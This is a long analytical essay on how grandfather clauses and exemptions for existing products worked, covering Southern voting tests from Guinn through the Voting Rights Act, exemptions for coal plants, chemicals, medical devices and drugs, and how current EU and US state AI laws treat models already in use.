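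Oklahoma lost little by dropping the reading test, since it had managed without one until August 1910. Dropping a rule that protected people from harm would be a greater loss. The result also depended on Oklahoma's exemption having no closing date. Louisiana and North Carolina had set closing dates for theirs, so later generations of white men would have faced the test. That would have made it harder to argue that the drafters in those states never wanted the test to operate without the exemption.

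### The Annapolis cases

On the same day the Court decided three lawsuits from Maryland in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Myers v. Anderson* (1915). A state law of 1908 had limited voting in Annapolis city elections to three groups of men:

- taxpayers with property assessed at 500 dollars or more;
- naturalised citizens and their adult sons;
- men entitled to vote in any state before 1 January 1868, and their lawful male descendants.

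There was no reading test, so a Black man born in the United States generally needed property to vote. Three Black men applied to register for the election of July 1909, and the registrars refused them by two votes to one. One of them, John Anderson, would have been entitled to vote in 1868 if he had been white, as would the second man's grandfather and the third man's father. Each applicant sued the two registrars who had voted against him and won damages.

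The Supreme Court upheld the awards. It treated the 1868 clause as the same device as Oklahoma's and called it "the keystone of the arch". The property rule was lawful by itself, because the justices could see a reason for it other than race. But the Court struck it down along with the 1868 clause, partly because keeping it would have had the absurd result that every man born in the United States needed 500 dollars' worth of property to vote, while naturalised citizens needed none. The earlier voting rules therefore still applied, and the new law did not protect the registrars from having to pay the awards.

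In a passage that Monnet quotes, the trial court had gone further, judging the law by its "meaning, intention, and effect" and noting that Black men had been voting in Maryland for forty years. The Supreme Court kept to the narrower approach of *Guinn*, in which a voting rule could survive, however unequal its effects, if the justices could see some reason for it other than race.

### What the ruling left standing

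By June 1915 every statewide clause except Oklahoma's had closed to new voters, so the Court struck down a device that had already served most of its purpose. Du Bois complained that the clause had stood for seventeen years, which amazed even white Southerners. He still welcomed the decision because it confirmed that the Fifteenth Amendment was valid and that Black citizens had a right to vote on the same terms as others.

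The ruling did not affect literacy tests, property requirements or poll taxes that applied to everyone on paper, and it did not limit a registrar's freedom to decide who had passed. The soldiers' exemptions were harder to attack in this way because they had no cut-off date. A note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Monnet cites, had argued that they were clearly constitutional, since lawmakers had long treated military service as a legitimate ground for special treatment. Monnet expected other Southern states to copy the soldiers' exemptions if the courts struck down the clauses that relied on dates.

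Within a week of the ruling, The Tulsa Star (1915) reported that some people in Oklahoma wanted the legislature to meet at once, and in 1916 the state adopted a replacement law.

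## Why did the effects outlast the exemption?

The Supreme Court voided Oklahoma's exemption in June 1915, but men who had registered under a grandfather clause stayed on the voter rolls. For the next fifty years, officials in several Southern states found new ways to spare these men, and most white voters after them, from the tests they gave other people. In 1965 the courts settled on a remedy, and Congress began to abolish the tests.

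### Oklahoma's twelve days

Oklahoma had no statewide voter registration until February 1916, eight months after the decision. The registration law it then passed, which the Tenth Circuit's *Lane v. Wilson* (1938) reproduces, required registrars to issue a certificate to everyone who had voted in the November 1914 general election, without waiting for an application. If a registrar failed to issue one, the person could vote anyway.

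Other qualified adults had to apply between 30 April and 11 May 1916. Anyone who could convince the registrar that he had been ill or away from the county had until the end of June. People who came of age or moved in afterward could register before later elections. But an adult who was already qualified in the spring of 1916 and missed the dates could never register.

Oklahoma had held the 1914 election under its grandfather clause, so a list of people who voted that year was a list of people the clause had let through. A list from 1908, two years before the reading test, would also have included Black voters. Comparing the two dates shows the purpose of choosing 1914, just as a comparison of dates had shown the purpose of the original clause in 1915.

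The 1916 law differed from the earlier Southern clauses, which ignored existing voters and used cutoff dates in the 1860s. Oklahoma's law protected existing voters, much as a modern exemption protects existing models. It discriminated because an unlawful rule had determined who those voters were.

A Black man named Lane, who had lived in the village of Red Bird since 1908, testified that he had voted in 1910 and 1912 but not afterwards. In October 1934 he and several other Black residents asked their precinct registrar to enrol them, and the registrar refused. According to Lane, the registrar said the "higherups" had told him not to register any Black people. The officials denied this. Lane sued them for $5,000.

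The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and nearby states, ruled against him. It accepted that no Black person had voted in 1914, but thought that some white people had probably missed that election too, and they had the same few days in 1916 to register. Among the people who had to apply, the law made no distinction of race. But this comparison leaves out the white people who had voted in 1914 and did not have to apply, while by the court's own account every Black adult in the state did.

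In May 1939, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Lane v. Wilson* and held that the law violated the Fifteenth Amendment. The vote was six to two, according to Wikipedia. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Amendment "nullifies sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination". He objected that Oklahoma had given lifelong voting rights to the white citizens whom the grandfather clause had protected, while placing a new burden on Black citizens. By then the law was 23 years old, so a man it had shut out at 21 when it took effect was 44.

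### From a written exemption to the registrar's judgement

Louisiana took longer to replace its clause. A convention met in 1921 to write a new constitution, and the press reported that it had to revise the voting rules because of the 1915 decision. Former governor Ruffin Pleasant, who chaired the suffrage committee, proposed limiting the vote to people who had lived north of the twentieth parallel before 12 October 1492, presumably meaning their descendants. This was a grandfather clause with the date moved back almost four centuries, and it would have allowed families from Europe to vote while excluding most of those from Africa.

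The committee met in secret and kept no minutes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, the committee dropped the 1492 plan and chose the understanding clause. The court called this the interpretation test because an applicant had to "give a reasonable interpretation" of any section of the state or federal constitution.

Thomas Kernan, the delegate who had published the 1898 convention's forecasts, had also explained why the convention refused this test. He wrote that it set no standard, since there were as many tests as there were articles in the constitution, and that the registrar's power put his decisions practically out of reach of a court. After 1915 these were reasons to adopt the test. It contained no date, so a judge could not ask why the drafters had chosen a particular one.

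Louisiana registrars hardly used the interpretation test for thirty years. The Democratic Party let only white people vote in its primaries, and no other election in the state mattered, so few Black residents had a reason to register. In 1944 the Supreme Court ended white primaries. Black registration in the state rose from 1,029 that year to 161,410 in 1956, when it made up 15 per cent of the roll.

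The legislature had meanwhile set up a committee to preserve segregation. Its chairman, state senator William Rainach, was also the first president of the Association of Citizens Councils, a private segregationist group. In 1956 the association published a manual, which the state distributed to registrars, telling them to strike unqualified voters off the rolls and then enforce the interpretation test strictly.

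Council members began by challenging the registration cards of Black voters. They objected to errors that were just as common on white voters' cards, and in one parish they corrected the mistakes on their own cards. In Ouachita and East Feliciana parishes they challenged Black voters for never having interpreted the constitution, although no registrar there had asked anyone to. Most people who were removed from the rolls had to register again, and this time they had to pass the test. White voters whom nobody had challenged never had to take it, and the district court said they were "in effect" exempt.

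No text excused them this time. The test had been law since 1921, and white voters escaped it because nobody applied it to them.

Registrars also chose which section of the state constitution an applicant had to explain, and Louisiana's alone had 443. They often gave white applicants short sections on subjects such as free speech, and one registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as an interpretation. A Black applicant gave a nearly exact paraphrase of a section on taxing railway rolling stock and failed. Some white applicants saw cards with sample answers, and one signed the sample card by mistake.

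In the 21 parishes where the federal government proved that registrars had used the test, Black registration fell from 25,361 to 10,351 by August 1962, while white registration stayed at about 162,000. The drop includes people whom the Citizens Councils had struck off the rolls, so it overstates the effect of the test alone. But the test also kept those people from registering again.

In *Schnell v. Davis* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court had already affirmed a judgment against a similar test, an Alabama rule that voters must "understand and explain" any article of the federal constitution, citing *Lane v. Wilson* as authority. The Louisiana judges followed that decision in December 1963 and barred the interpretation test, which they called "another grandfather clause", throughout the state.

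### Why an equal test kept the rolls unequal

In August 1962, while the case was pending, Louisiana's State Board of Registration introduced a replacement, a "citizenship test". An applicant drew one of ten cards, each with six multiple-choice questions, and had to answer four correctly. The state described the test as objective and uniform, and it would have removed most of the registrars' discretion if they gave it honestly.

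The new test applied only to people who were not yet on the rolls. Under permanent registration, a voter who had enrolled under easy rules never had to meet the harder ones. Louisiana required permanent registration in parishes with a city of more than 100,000 people and allowed it in the others. *Freezing Voter Qualifications To Aid Negro Registration*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes how difficult tests combined with permanent registration secure political dominance for those who registered earlier and, if registrars had turned people away because of race, perpetuate that discrimination.

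Madison Parish, in north-east Louisiana, shows how this worked. No Black resident had registered to vote there in the twentieth century before *United States v. Ward* came to trial in December 1962, according to the Fifth Circuit appeals court's 1965 ruling in the case. Katherine Ward had been the registrar since 1955, and her mother had held the job for 31 years before her.

The registrars kept the roll white without a literacy test by telling Black applicants to bring two registered voters to identify them, when every registered voter was white. In 1954 the sheriff told a group of Black applicants that none would register while he held office, and nobody tried again until August 1961. Ward knew most white residents personally, so she seldom asked them for proof. Until September 1962 she did not test applicants' literacy or knowledge, and used the form only to record facts such as age and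 residence.

| Madison Parish | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of voting age, 1960 | 3,334 | 5,181 |
| Registered, 31 December 1960 | 2,713 | 0 |
| Registered, 1 August 1962 | 1,760 | 0 |
| Registered, 28 February 1963 | 1,918 | 174 |

White registration dropped after 1960 because the parish started a new roll every four years, and one began in January 1961. In September 1962 Ward introduced the citizenship test and began requiring applicants to write part of the Constitution's preamble from dictation. At about the same time she stopped requiring the two witnesses. In February 1963, two months after the trial, the parish's governing body switched to permanent registration, so the 1,760 white voters who had enrolled without a test would never have to take one.

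Suppose Ward had then given the new tests with complete fairness, every unregistered adult had applied, and a fifth of the applicants of each race had passed. Based on the 1960 population, 315 more white residents would have joined the 1,760 already registered, for a total of 2,075, compared with 1,036 Black residents. White residents were 39 per cent of the parish's adults but would have made up two-thirds of its registered voters. Black voters would have outnumbered white voters only if more than 49 per cent of applicants had passed.

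The Fifth Circuit recognised that a hard test would also have shut out many new white applicants. But the people who already controlled the parish's government would have kept control of it.

Louisiana also protected some voters in writing. Until 1960 it allowed people who could not read to register. An amendment that year apparently ended this, but it barred the state from removing anyone registered by 8 November 1960 for being illiterate. In Madison Parish, the illiterate voters who had registered before 1961, all of whom were white, did not even have to join the new roll.

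### The North Carolina roll of 1908

North Carolina adopted a literacy test alongside the exemption and closed its permanent roll of exempt voters in December 1908. The youngest men on the roll were in their early seventies when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the test in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959).

Louise Lassiter, a Black citizen of the state, had refused to take the test, and the registrar had refused to enrol her. All sides accepted that the grandfather clause was void. The Democrats had written into the constitution their promise that the clause and the test would "stand or fall together". If that promise still held, the test was void too.

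North Carolina's supreme court found that the promise had lapsed. In 1945 the state had amended the suffrage article to say that anyone with "the qualifications set out in this Article" could vote. The state court read this as adopting the literacy test again, without the sentence that tied it to the exemption. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this reading and upheld the test. Republicans and Populists had warned poor white men of this outcome in 1900, but it came so late that the men on the old roll had little to lose.

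Lassiter also pointed out that some of the men who enrolled before December 1908 might still be voting. The justices agreed that if those men could vote without a test while she had to pass one, white voters would be getting a privilege that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids. But nobody had raised the point in the state courts, so the justices left it open for her separate federal case.

### Test everyone again, or judge newcomers by the old standard

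There were two ways to hold old and new voters to the same standard. The state could cancel the rolls and make everyone register again under the new test, or registrars could judge newcomers by the easier standard that white applicants had met. Lawyers call the second approach the freezing principle, because it freezes the old standard for as long as the earlier discrimination affects the rolls.

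The district court for Louisiana preferred re-registration, calling it "the only completely fair and effective means" of removing the old test's effects. Louisiana had re-registered everyone when it changed the qualifications in 1898 and 1921. But when registrars revived the interpretation test in the 1950s, voters re-registered only in parishes that already renewed their rolls periodically. The state did not re-register voters when it introduced the citizenship test either.

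But the judges did not order re-registration, because they thought a federal court should interfere with state procedures no more than clearly necessary. They also rejected a narrower version, in which officials would remove only the white voters who had registered improperly. That would have caused hardship and endless lawsuits, and done nothing for Black residents who had been turned away or had never dared to apply. Registrars had kept such poor records that nobody could identify most of these people. The Fifth Circuit later added that removing white voters would correct violations of state law but not the racial discrimination.

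So the district court barred registrars in the 21 parishes from using the new citizenship test on anyone who had been old enough to vote and living there before 3 August 1962. The ban would end when a parish re-registered all its voters, which meant giving white voters the new test too, or when the state satisfied the court that the old test no longer had any discriminatory effect.

In November 1962 the state had 37,365 illiterate people on its voter rolls, and the court considered the new test much harder than anything white applicants had faced.

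Judge West dissented, objecting that the government had raised the citizenship test only after both sides had submitted the case, and that the majority was blocking a test it had not found unconstitutional. The Fifth Circuit had expressed a related doubt in October 1963, when it refused to freeze the standards in Dallas County, Alabama. It refused partly because registrars there had broken state law by being lax with white applicants, and a freeze would have made that breach permanent.

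The Louisiana judges replied with the case of the San Francisco laundries, which the Supreme Court had decided in 1886. The city required a licence for a laundry in a wooden building, and it gave licences to white owners but refused them to Chinese owners. The requirement itself was acceptable, but if the city had only promised to be fair to new applicants, the white owners would have kept an advantage they had gained unlawfully. The judges thought the city could enforce the rule only after revoking every licence and issuing new ones on equal terms.

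In March 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the whole order in *Louisiana v. United States*. Justice Hugo Black wrote of the interpretation test, "This is not a test, but a trap". He held that a court in such a case has a duty to remove the effects of past discrimination as far as possible and to prevent more of it. Louisiana could not use the citizenship test until it could apply it "to all or to none".

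The trial judge in Madison Parish had found flagrant discrimination but ordered only equal treatment from then on, so Ward could keep using the new tests as long as she gave them to everybody. In August 1965 the Fifth Circuit reversed him and imposed a freeze that was broader than the Louisiana order in two ways. It covered people who had only recently turned 21 or moved to the parish, because they too would be voting alongside 1,760 people who had never taken a test, and it had to last at least two years, because more than 5,000 Black residents were still unregistered.

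Under the Fifth Circuit's decree, an applicant had to be a citizen, be at least 21, meet the residence requirement and have no disqualifying conviction. He also had to read and copy out part of the preamble, and the registrar could not mark him down for spelling. The trial judge had found that white applicants took no literacy test, so the decree was slightly stricter than the old practice for them.

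A freeze gives up whatever the new standard was meant to achieve. That was a small loss for a voting test but could be a much larger one for a safety test for AI models. The Louisiana judges thought they were giving up little, because they saw no connection between being an informed voter and being able to interpret any section a registrar might pick. They thought the citizenship test could appeal only to people who wanted a government elected by a small elite.

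### The end of the tests

President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act on 6 August 1965, five days before the Madison Parish ruling. Until then the government had to prove discrimination one registrar or one state at a time, and the Madison Parish case had taken almost four years. The Act immediately suspended literacy and interpretation tests, without a trial, in any state or county that had used a test in November 1964 and where fewer than half of adults were registered then or voted in that month's presidential election. These conditions covered Louisiana, five other Southern states and part of North Carolina.

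Congress had applied the second remedy broadly. Existing voters stayed registered, and newcomers no longer had to pass a test that most of those voters had never taken. A state or county could reinstate its test only by persuading a federal court in Washington that it had not used one to discriminate during the previous five years.

In 1969 the Supreme Court refused to let Gaston County, North Carolina, reinstate its literacy test. The county had given Black children worse schools than white children, so even an impartial test would have penalised Black adults for the schooling the county had denied them. Owen Fiss's paper *Gaston County v. United States* (1969) called the decision the "fruition" of the freezing principle. Courts had previously considered whether white voters had faced the same test, but here the Court considered whether Black applicants had had the same chance to prepare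 for it.

Congress banned literacy tests in the whole country for five years in 1970, and made the ban permanent in 1975.

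## What happened when other safety rules exempted existing products?

The 1970 Clean Air Act set national pollution limits for new power plants and left existing ones to the states. In 1976 Congress made similar allowances for chemicals and medical devices already on sale. Many of the exempt products were still in use decades later, and makers of new medical devices found that their products could inherit the exemption from older ones. By contrast, Congress ordered regulators in 1962 to review drugs already on sale, and by 1984 the regulators had ruled on about 95 per cent of them.

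### Power plants that were supposed to retire

Under the 1970 law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for new plants. A large coal boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide, a gas that harms the lungs and causes acid rain, per million British thermal units of heat. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires owners to get a permit before building a plant. Large new boilers also had to remove up to 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise give off. In practice, owners had to buy scrubbers, which strip the gas from the smoke.

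Boilers that already existed in 1977 were exempt from New Source Review unless the owner made a "major modification", a change that would significantly increase the plant's emissions. Lawmakers expected these boilers to close without further action. According to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), people at the time put the economic life of a coal plant at about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee thought that most of the 200 coal plants already more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. Yet over 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still working in 2018.

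The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that 1,485 fossil-fuel generating units from 1978 or earlier were still running in 2010 (*Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*, 2012). They produced 45 per cent of the electricity from fossil fuels but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. The exemption cannot explain the whole gap, because the old units burned mostly coal and many of the new ones burned gas. But even among coal units, only 26 per cent of the old ones had sulphur controls, compared with 63 per cent of the new ones.

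A rule that applies only to new plants gives owners a reason to keep old ones. Suppose a new plant would cost 800 million dollars and save 900 million in running costs over its life. If it must also have a scrubber, which EPA priced at 269 to 329 million dollars for a typical 700-megawatt coal unit, the total cost exceeds the savings and the owner does better to keep the old plant. Academics call this the "old plant effect", according to Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016). By 2012, almost 40 per cent of US coal capacity was more than 40 years old.

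### How much difference the exemption made

Old plants might have lasted just as long without the exemption, so economists have tried to isolate its effect. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of a 2022 paper, compared exempt boilers with boilers under New Source Review and accounted for each state's sulphur rules. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent. It also added about 1,150 running hours a year, or roughly 48 days.

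Those figures imply that 1.6 per cent of boilers retired each year with the exemption, and about 4 per cent would have retired without it. After 30 years at those rates, 62 of every 100 boilers would still be running with the exemption, and 29 without it.

Exempt boilers are hard to compare with non-exempt ones because they are older by definition and differ in design as well as legal status. The economists argue that this should make their estimate of the exemption's effect on retirement too low, since older boilers are less efficient and owners would be expected to scrap them sooner. Their estimate of the damage is much less certain. The 2022 version of the study put the cost of the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $65 billion a year, but the published version put it at up to $2.5 billion, even though the estimated effect on retirement had grown. Revesz, a co-author of the study, is a prominent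 critic of the exemption.

Earlier researchers mostly agreed that the exemption made the industry's equipment older, but some found no sign that it made the air dirtier. Nelson (1993) and two co-authors studied 44 private utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that regulation had raised the average age of equipment by 3.29 years, or about a quarter, but that the extra age had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Without any regulation, emissions per unit of electricity would have been about a third higher, which suggests that the law did much better than no law even though it exempted old plants.

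Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, offers an explanation for how plants could get older without the air getting worse. He modelled owners deciding in each period whether to replace the boiler, add a scrubber or burn cleaner coal, and fitted the model to data from 1985 to 1995. In his simulations, stricter limits on new boilers discouraged owners from building them but did not raise emissions, because most of the unbuilt boilers would have burned coal.

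Ending the exemption would have had a far larger effect. Heutel estimates that if Congress had abolished it in 1985, emissions in 1995 would have been 60 per cent lower. In 1985, 87 per cent of boilers were exempt from the 1970 limits, so abolishing the exemption would have meant regulating nearly the whole industry for the first time. There is therefore fairly weak support here for the fear that an exemption makes a strict rule backfire. There is stronger evidence that the exemption prevented most of the emissions cuts the rule could have achieved.

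The effect also seems to depend on the cost of compliance. Few printers face costs close to the price of a scrubber, and Bialek and colleagues cite a study by the economist Arik Levinson that found no significant link between exemptions and the age of plants in commercial printing and paint manufacturing.

### The fight over repairs

The exemption ended when an owner made a major modification, but EPA's rules did not count "routine maintenance, repair or replacement" as one. An owner who replaced worn parts one after another could keep an old plant running indefinitely, as long as each job counted as routine. Regulators hardly enforced the limit before the late 1990s.

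Duke Energy, a power company in the Carolinas, made extensive repairs to exempt plants that a company would normally have scrapped. Bialek and colleagues cite court documents in which a company representative admitted that some of these plants were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit (presumably not adjusted for inflation). EPA sued over 29 projects at eight plants, according to *United States v. Duke Energy Corporation* (2003).

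In August 2003, two federal judges ruled within three weeks of each other on EPA's narrow reading of "routine" (Friedland and McAfee 2003). An Ohio judge accepted it in a case against Ohio Edison, which had spent about $136 million on eleven projects at a single plant, and a North Carolina judge rejected it in the Duke case.

EPA and Duke also disagreed about how to measure an increase in emissions. EPA compared annual totals, while Duke wanted to compare hourly rates. A boiler might run 4,000 hours a year when worn out and 7,000 after a repair but pollute at the same hourly rate, so Duke's measure would show no increase. The Supreme Court ruled against Duke on this point in 2007. Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* describes the ruling as closing part of the loophole.

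EPA had meanwhile tried to widen the loophole with a rule letting owners replace equipment worth up to 20 per cent of a unit's value without review, even if emissions rose. Read literally, the rule would have let an owner rebuild a plant a fifth at a time. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in March 2006 because the statute covers "any physical change" that increases emissions, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *New York v. EPA* (2006).

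Others thought the agency had been too strict. *New Source Review* (2006), from the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, argues that since 1989 EPA had departed from what Congress wanted by using the modification rule to force existing plants to install controls meant for new ones.

The dispute is about what Congress meant the exemption to do. If it meant to spare old plants until they expanded, EPA was overreaching. According to GAO, Congress let existing plants delay installing pollution controls but expected all of them to eventually install them or shut down. That expectation won't be met if owners can keep renewing a plant indefinitely without adding controls.

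A strict reading also has a drawback, because owners may skip upgrades that would end a plant's exemption. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that when the EPA stepped up enforcement, owners invested less in the plants most at risk of losing their exemption. They found no discernible effect on emissions, so the missed upgrades apparently did little harm.

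### Was the exemption a mistake in 1970?

Revesz and Lienke call the exemption the "tragic flaw" of the Clean Air Act. The law professor Craig Oren disagrees, pointing out in *Struggling for Context* (2016) that old plants were never free of regulation. Congress required each state to bring its air up to national health standards, within three years where health was at stake, and a state could shut down a plant that stood in the way. National limits for new plants had a separate purpose. They were meant to stop regions with clean air from luring factories away from regions with dirty air, a reason that did not apply to existing plants.

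In 1970, old coal plants looked like a temporary problem. Some utilities were switching to oil, and many people expected nuclear power to replace coal. The 1973 oil embargo and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island made both alternatives less attractive. States also found that they could often meet the air standards without controlling pollution from their coal plants, partly because tall chimneys sent the smoke elsewhere.

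Oren concedes that Revesz and Lienke are "almost certainly right" that the exemption prolonged the plants' lives. But he argues that the main incentive to keep them running was the scrubber requirement, which Congress laid the ground for only in 1977 and could not have foreseen when it passed the 1970 law. He shifts much of the blame from the exemption to the growing gap between the old rule and the new one. The exemption cost little when Congress granted it, but became worth hundreds of millions of dollars per plant once Congress tightened the rule for new plants.

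He also doubts that national limits on old plants would have worked. In 1972 Congress ordered EPA to set standards for power plants' cooling water intakes, which kill fish and other marine life, but EPA did not issue them until 2004. The same companies would have had the same influence over air standards.

Revesz and Lienke argue against open-ended exemptions because the owners who receive them keep lobbying to preserve them. They think Congress could have exempted each plant only until it was 30 years old.

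Later rules covered the old boilers regardless of their age. From 1995, a national trading programme required the largest power plants to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they released, and it was later extended to smaller plants. Many owners of exempt boilers then found it cheaper to burn low-sulphur coal or install a scrubber. The damage from the exemption shrank as these rules tightened.

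By contrast, the EPA recently removed carbon dioxide limits for both old and new power plants. On 14 September, it repealed most of its 2024 limits, including those for existing coal plants and for old coal units that undergo a large modification, arguing that they would have made many plants retire too early (EPA, 2026). It also repealed the strictest limits on new gas plants.

### Sixty-two thousand chemicals

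The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires EPA to review new chemicals. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the reviews began in the late 1970s, and their makers could keep selling them without supplying any safety data.

On paper, this exemption was milder than the one for power plants, because EPA could order tests on an old chemical and restrict it if the risk was unreasonable. But the agency had to gather the evidence at its own expense, and the chemical stayed on sale in the meantime.

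By 1994, EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2 per cent of the 62,000 existing chemicals, or roughly 1,200, according to GAO. In 2006, Stephenson, a GAO director, told a Senate committee that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200, or about one in 300. His testimony, *Chemical Regulation*, attributes this to the burden on EPA of obtaining the data. EPA had used the law to restrict only five chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*.

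EPA officials said the law gave them the powers they needed, and they collected some information through voluntary programmes. Many of the untested chemicals were probably harmless, and some may have gone out of production, so the low counts do not prove that the chemicals did much harm. But without data nobody could say which were harmless, so critics and defenders of the law had no good way to settle the question.

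Congress amended the law in 2016. EPA must now choose existing chemicals for review, evaluate their risks and address the risks it finds, with deadlines for these steps. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reports that the agency had missed most of its deadlines since then, for both new and existing chemicals, partly because it had not planned for the staff it needed. The amendment ended the exemption for existing chemicals in principle, but reviews are slow, and companies may sell the chemicals in the meantime.

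### The ancestry of a metal hip

Since 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to demand evidence that a high-risk medical device is safe and effective before its maker can sell it. Makers can often avoid this through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. They need only show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

The older device may also have reached the market because it resembled a still older one. Such a chain usually leads back to a device that was on sale before the 1976 law and never had to supply the evidence. The exemption for old devices therefore extends to new ones, with no limit on the length of the chain.

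Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced one of these family trees. They started with the ASR XL, a DePuy artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal socket, and traced the equivalence claims for its ball, sleeve and socket back through successive earlier devices. The tree contained 95 different devices. They add that many of the earlier devices in this system were never assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some are no longer used because of poor clinical results.

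A device that had failed in patients could thus help qualify its successor. Makers may also claim equivalence to part of an earlier device, so a new hip can combine a ball that resembles one old product with a socket that resembles another. Each comparison may look reasonable even though the finished implant differs a good deal from anything surgeons have used before. Small differences from one generation to the next can also add up.

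More than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hip implants, most of them between 2003 and 2010. Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan (2012), in *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, found compelling evidence that these implants fail more often than those made of other materials. One type failed in nearly half of patients within six years.

The full approval process might not have caught the problem, since a hip that fails after five or six years can look sound in a shorter trial. Rita Redberg, who was senior author on the ancestry study, said that even full approval does not always involve randomised clinical trials, and that she wanted both full approval and trials (UCSF, 2013). But the 510(k) route removed the best opportunity to look for the problem before half a million people had the implants.

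Like Oklahoma's voting clause, the 510(k) route has no closing date, so new products can keep qualifying through old ones.

### The drugs that regulators went back to check

From 1938 a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress also required companies to show that their drugs worked, including those already on sale. The FDA then had to re-review every drug it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962.

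The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment. The study began in April 1966, four years after the law, according to the academy's *Organized Collections*. The academy's reviewers assessed more than 3,400 drugs with over 16,000 claimed uses. The FDA asked the companies for data supporting their claims, reviewed the academy's reports and published its own findings.

By 1984, FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective for at least one claimed use and 1,051, about three in ten, effective for none, according to Wikipedia's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*. The other 167 were still undecided. A drug rated effective could still lose some of its claims.

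Many companies sold drugs that were identical or similar to the approved ones without asking FDA, and these copies outnumbered the approved drugs. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that each ruling on an approved drug also applied to its copies. If the original drug failed, companies had to stop selling the copies. If it passed, the makers of copies still had to apply for approval, though they could often use a shorter application. Under the 510(k) route, by contrast, a product that resembled an older one shared its exemption.

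The review is still not quite finished. FDA's latest ruling, on 27 May 2026, covered hormone tablets that combine oestrogen and androgen, in a case it opened in the 1970s. Five proceedings remain open, including those on amphetamines and slow-release nitroglycerin for the heart. FDA policy allows these drugs to stay on the market until the agency decides.

That policy rewards delay, because a company that FDA has ruled against can request a hearing and keep selling. FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* reports that an open hearing request was holding up the amphetamine case. The review also did not remove every unapproved product from pharmacies. *FDA Looks to Surge Approach to Complete DESI Reviews* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that as many as several thousand drugs that FDA had never approved as effective were still on sale in 2014, although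 many were simply illegal.

### When the exemption faded and when it stayed

The table shows the share of old products that regulators or owners had dealt with some decades after each law. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough. There is no similar count for medical devices.

| Old products | Law | Position later |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved 1938 to 1962 | 1962 | 95% had a ruling by 1984 |
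| Chemicals on the market in the late 1970s | 1976 | About 2% had a risk review by 1994 |
| Coal units from 1978 or earlier | 1977 | 26% had sulphur controls in 2010 |

The results for drugs and chemicals differed partly because EPA had about eighteen times as many products to consider as FDA. The two laws also set different requirements. Congress ordered FDA to evaluate all the old drugs, and companies had to support their own claims. EPA had to open a case against each chemical and find the evidence itself, so a chemical stayed exempt if the agency did nothing.

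Lawmakers could expect old products to disappear over time only if the products wore out. Power plants do wear out, but their owners could repair them for decades. Chemical formulas and the parameters of AI models never wear out, so a chemical leaves the market only when customers stop buying it or a regulator acts. Old medical devices could matter even after they fell out of use, because a new hip implant could be cleared based on its similarity to one that surgeons no longer used.

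A grace period with a fixed end date can bring existing facilities under strict rules when waiting for them to age out does not. The Clean Water Act of 1972 gave existing factories five years to meet a fairly lax standard and another six to meet one almost as strict as the standard for new factories. Revesz and Lienke credit these standards, together with those for new factories, with eliminating most of the water pollution from pipes and other identifiable outlets. Oren replies that water was an easier case because existing factories already needed federal permits under an older law.

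The factories had to meet those dates, but the deadlines Congress set for chemicals in 2016 apply to EPA. When the agency misses one, the manufacturer can keep selling the old chemical without penalty.

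## Do current AI laws exempt models already in use?

The main AI laws mostly cover models already in use, but they impose fewer duties on old models than on new ones. The European Union has given developers of older general-purpose models until 2 August 2027 to meet the rules that newer models must already meet, including safety evaluations of the most powerful ones. California requires its largest developers to write a safety plan that covers all their frontier models, old and new, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. But in all three states, a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it releases or substantially modifies that model. The broadest exemption is in European law and covers finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants.

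### Four ways to treat what already exists

Lawmakers who add a requirement can treat existing products in four ways. Under a lasting exemption, the product never has to meet the requirement. An exemption until modified ends when the owner changes the product enough for the law to treat it as new. A grace period gives the owner extra time to comply in full. With no exemption, the requirement applies to existing and new products alike.

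| Treatment | Earlier example | AI rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting exemption | In practice, most chemicals on the US market in the late 1970s | None based on a date |
| Exemption until modified | US coal boilers that existed in 1977 | EU rules for high-risk systems in private use; state reports on individual frontier models |
| Grace period | US factories under the Clean Water Act | EU rules for general-purpose models, for systems that public authorities use, and for marking AI-generated content |
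| No exemption | Drugs on sale in the US in 1962 | EU bans on certain uses of AI; state safety plans and incident reports |

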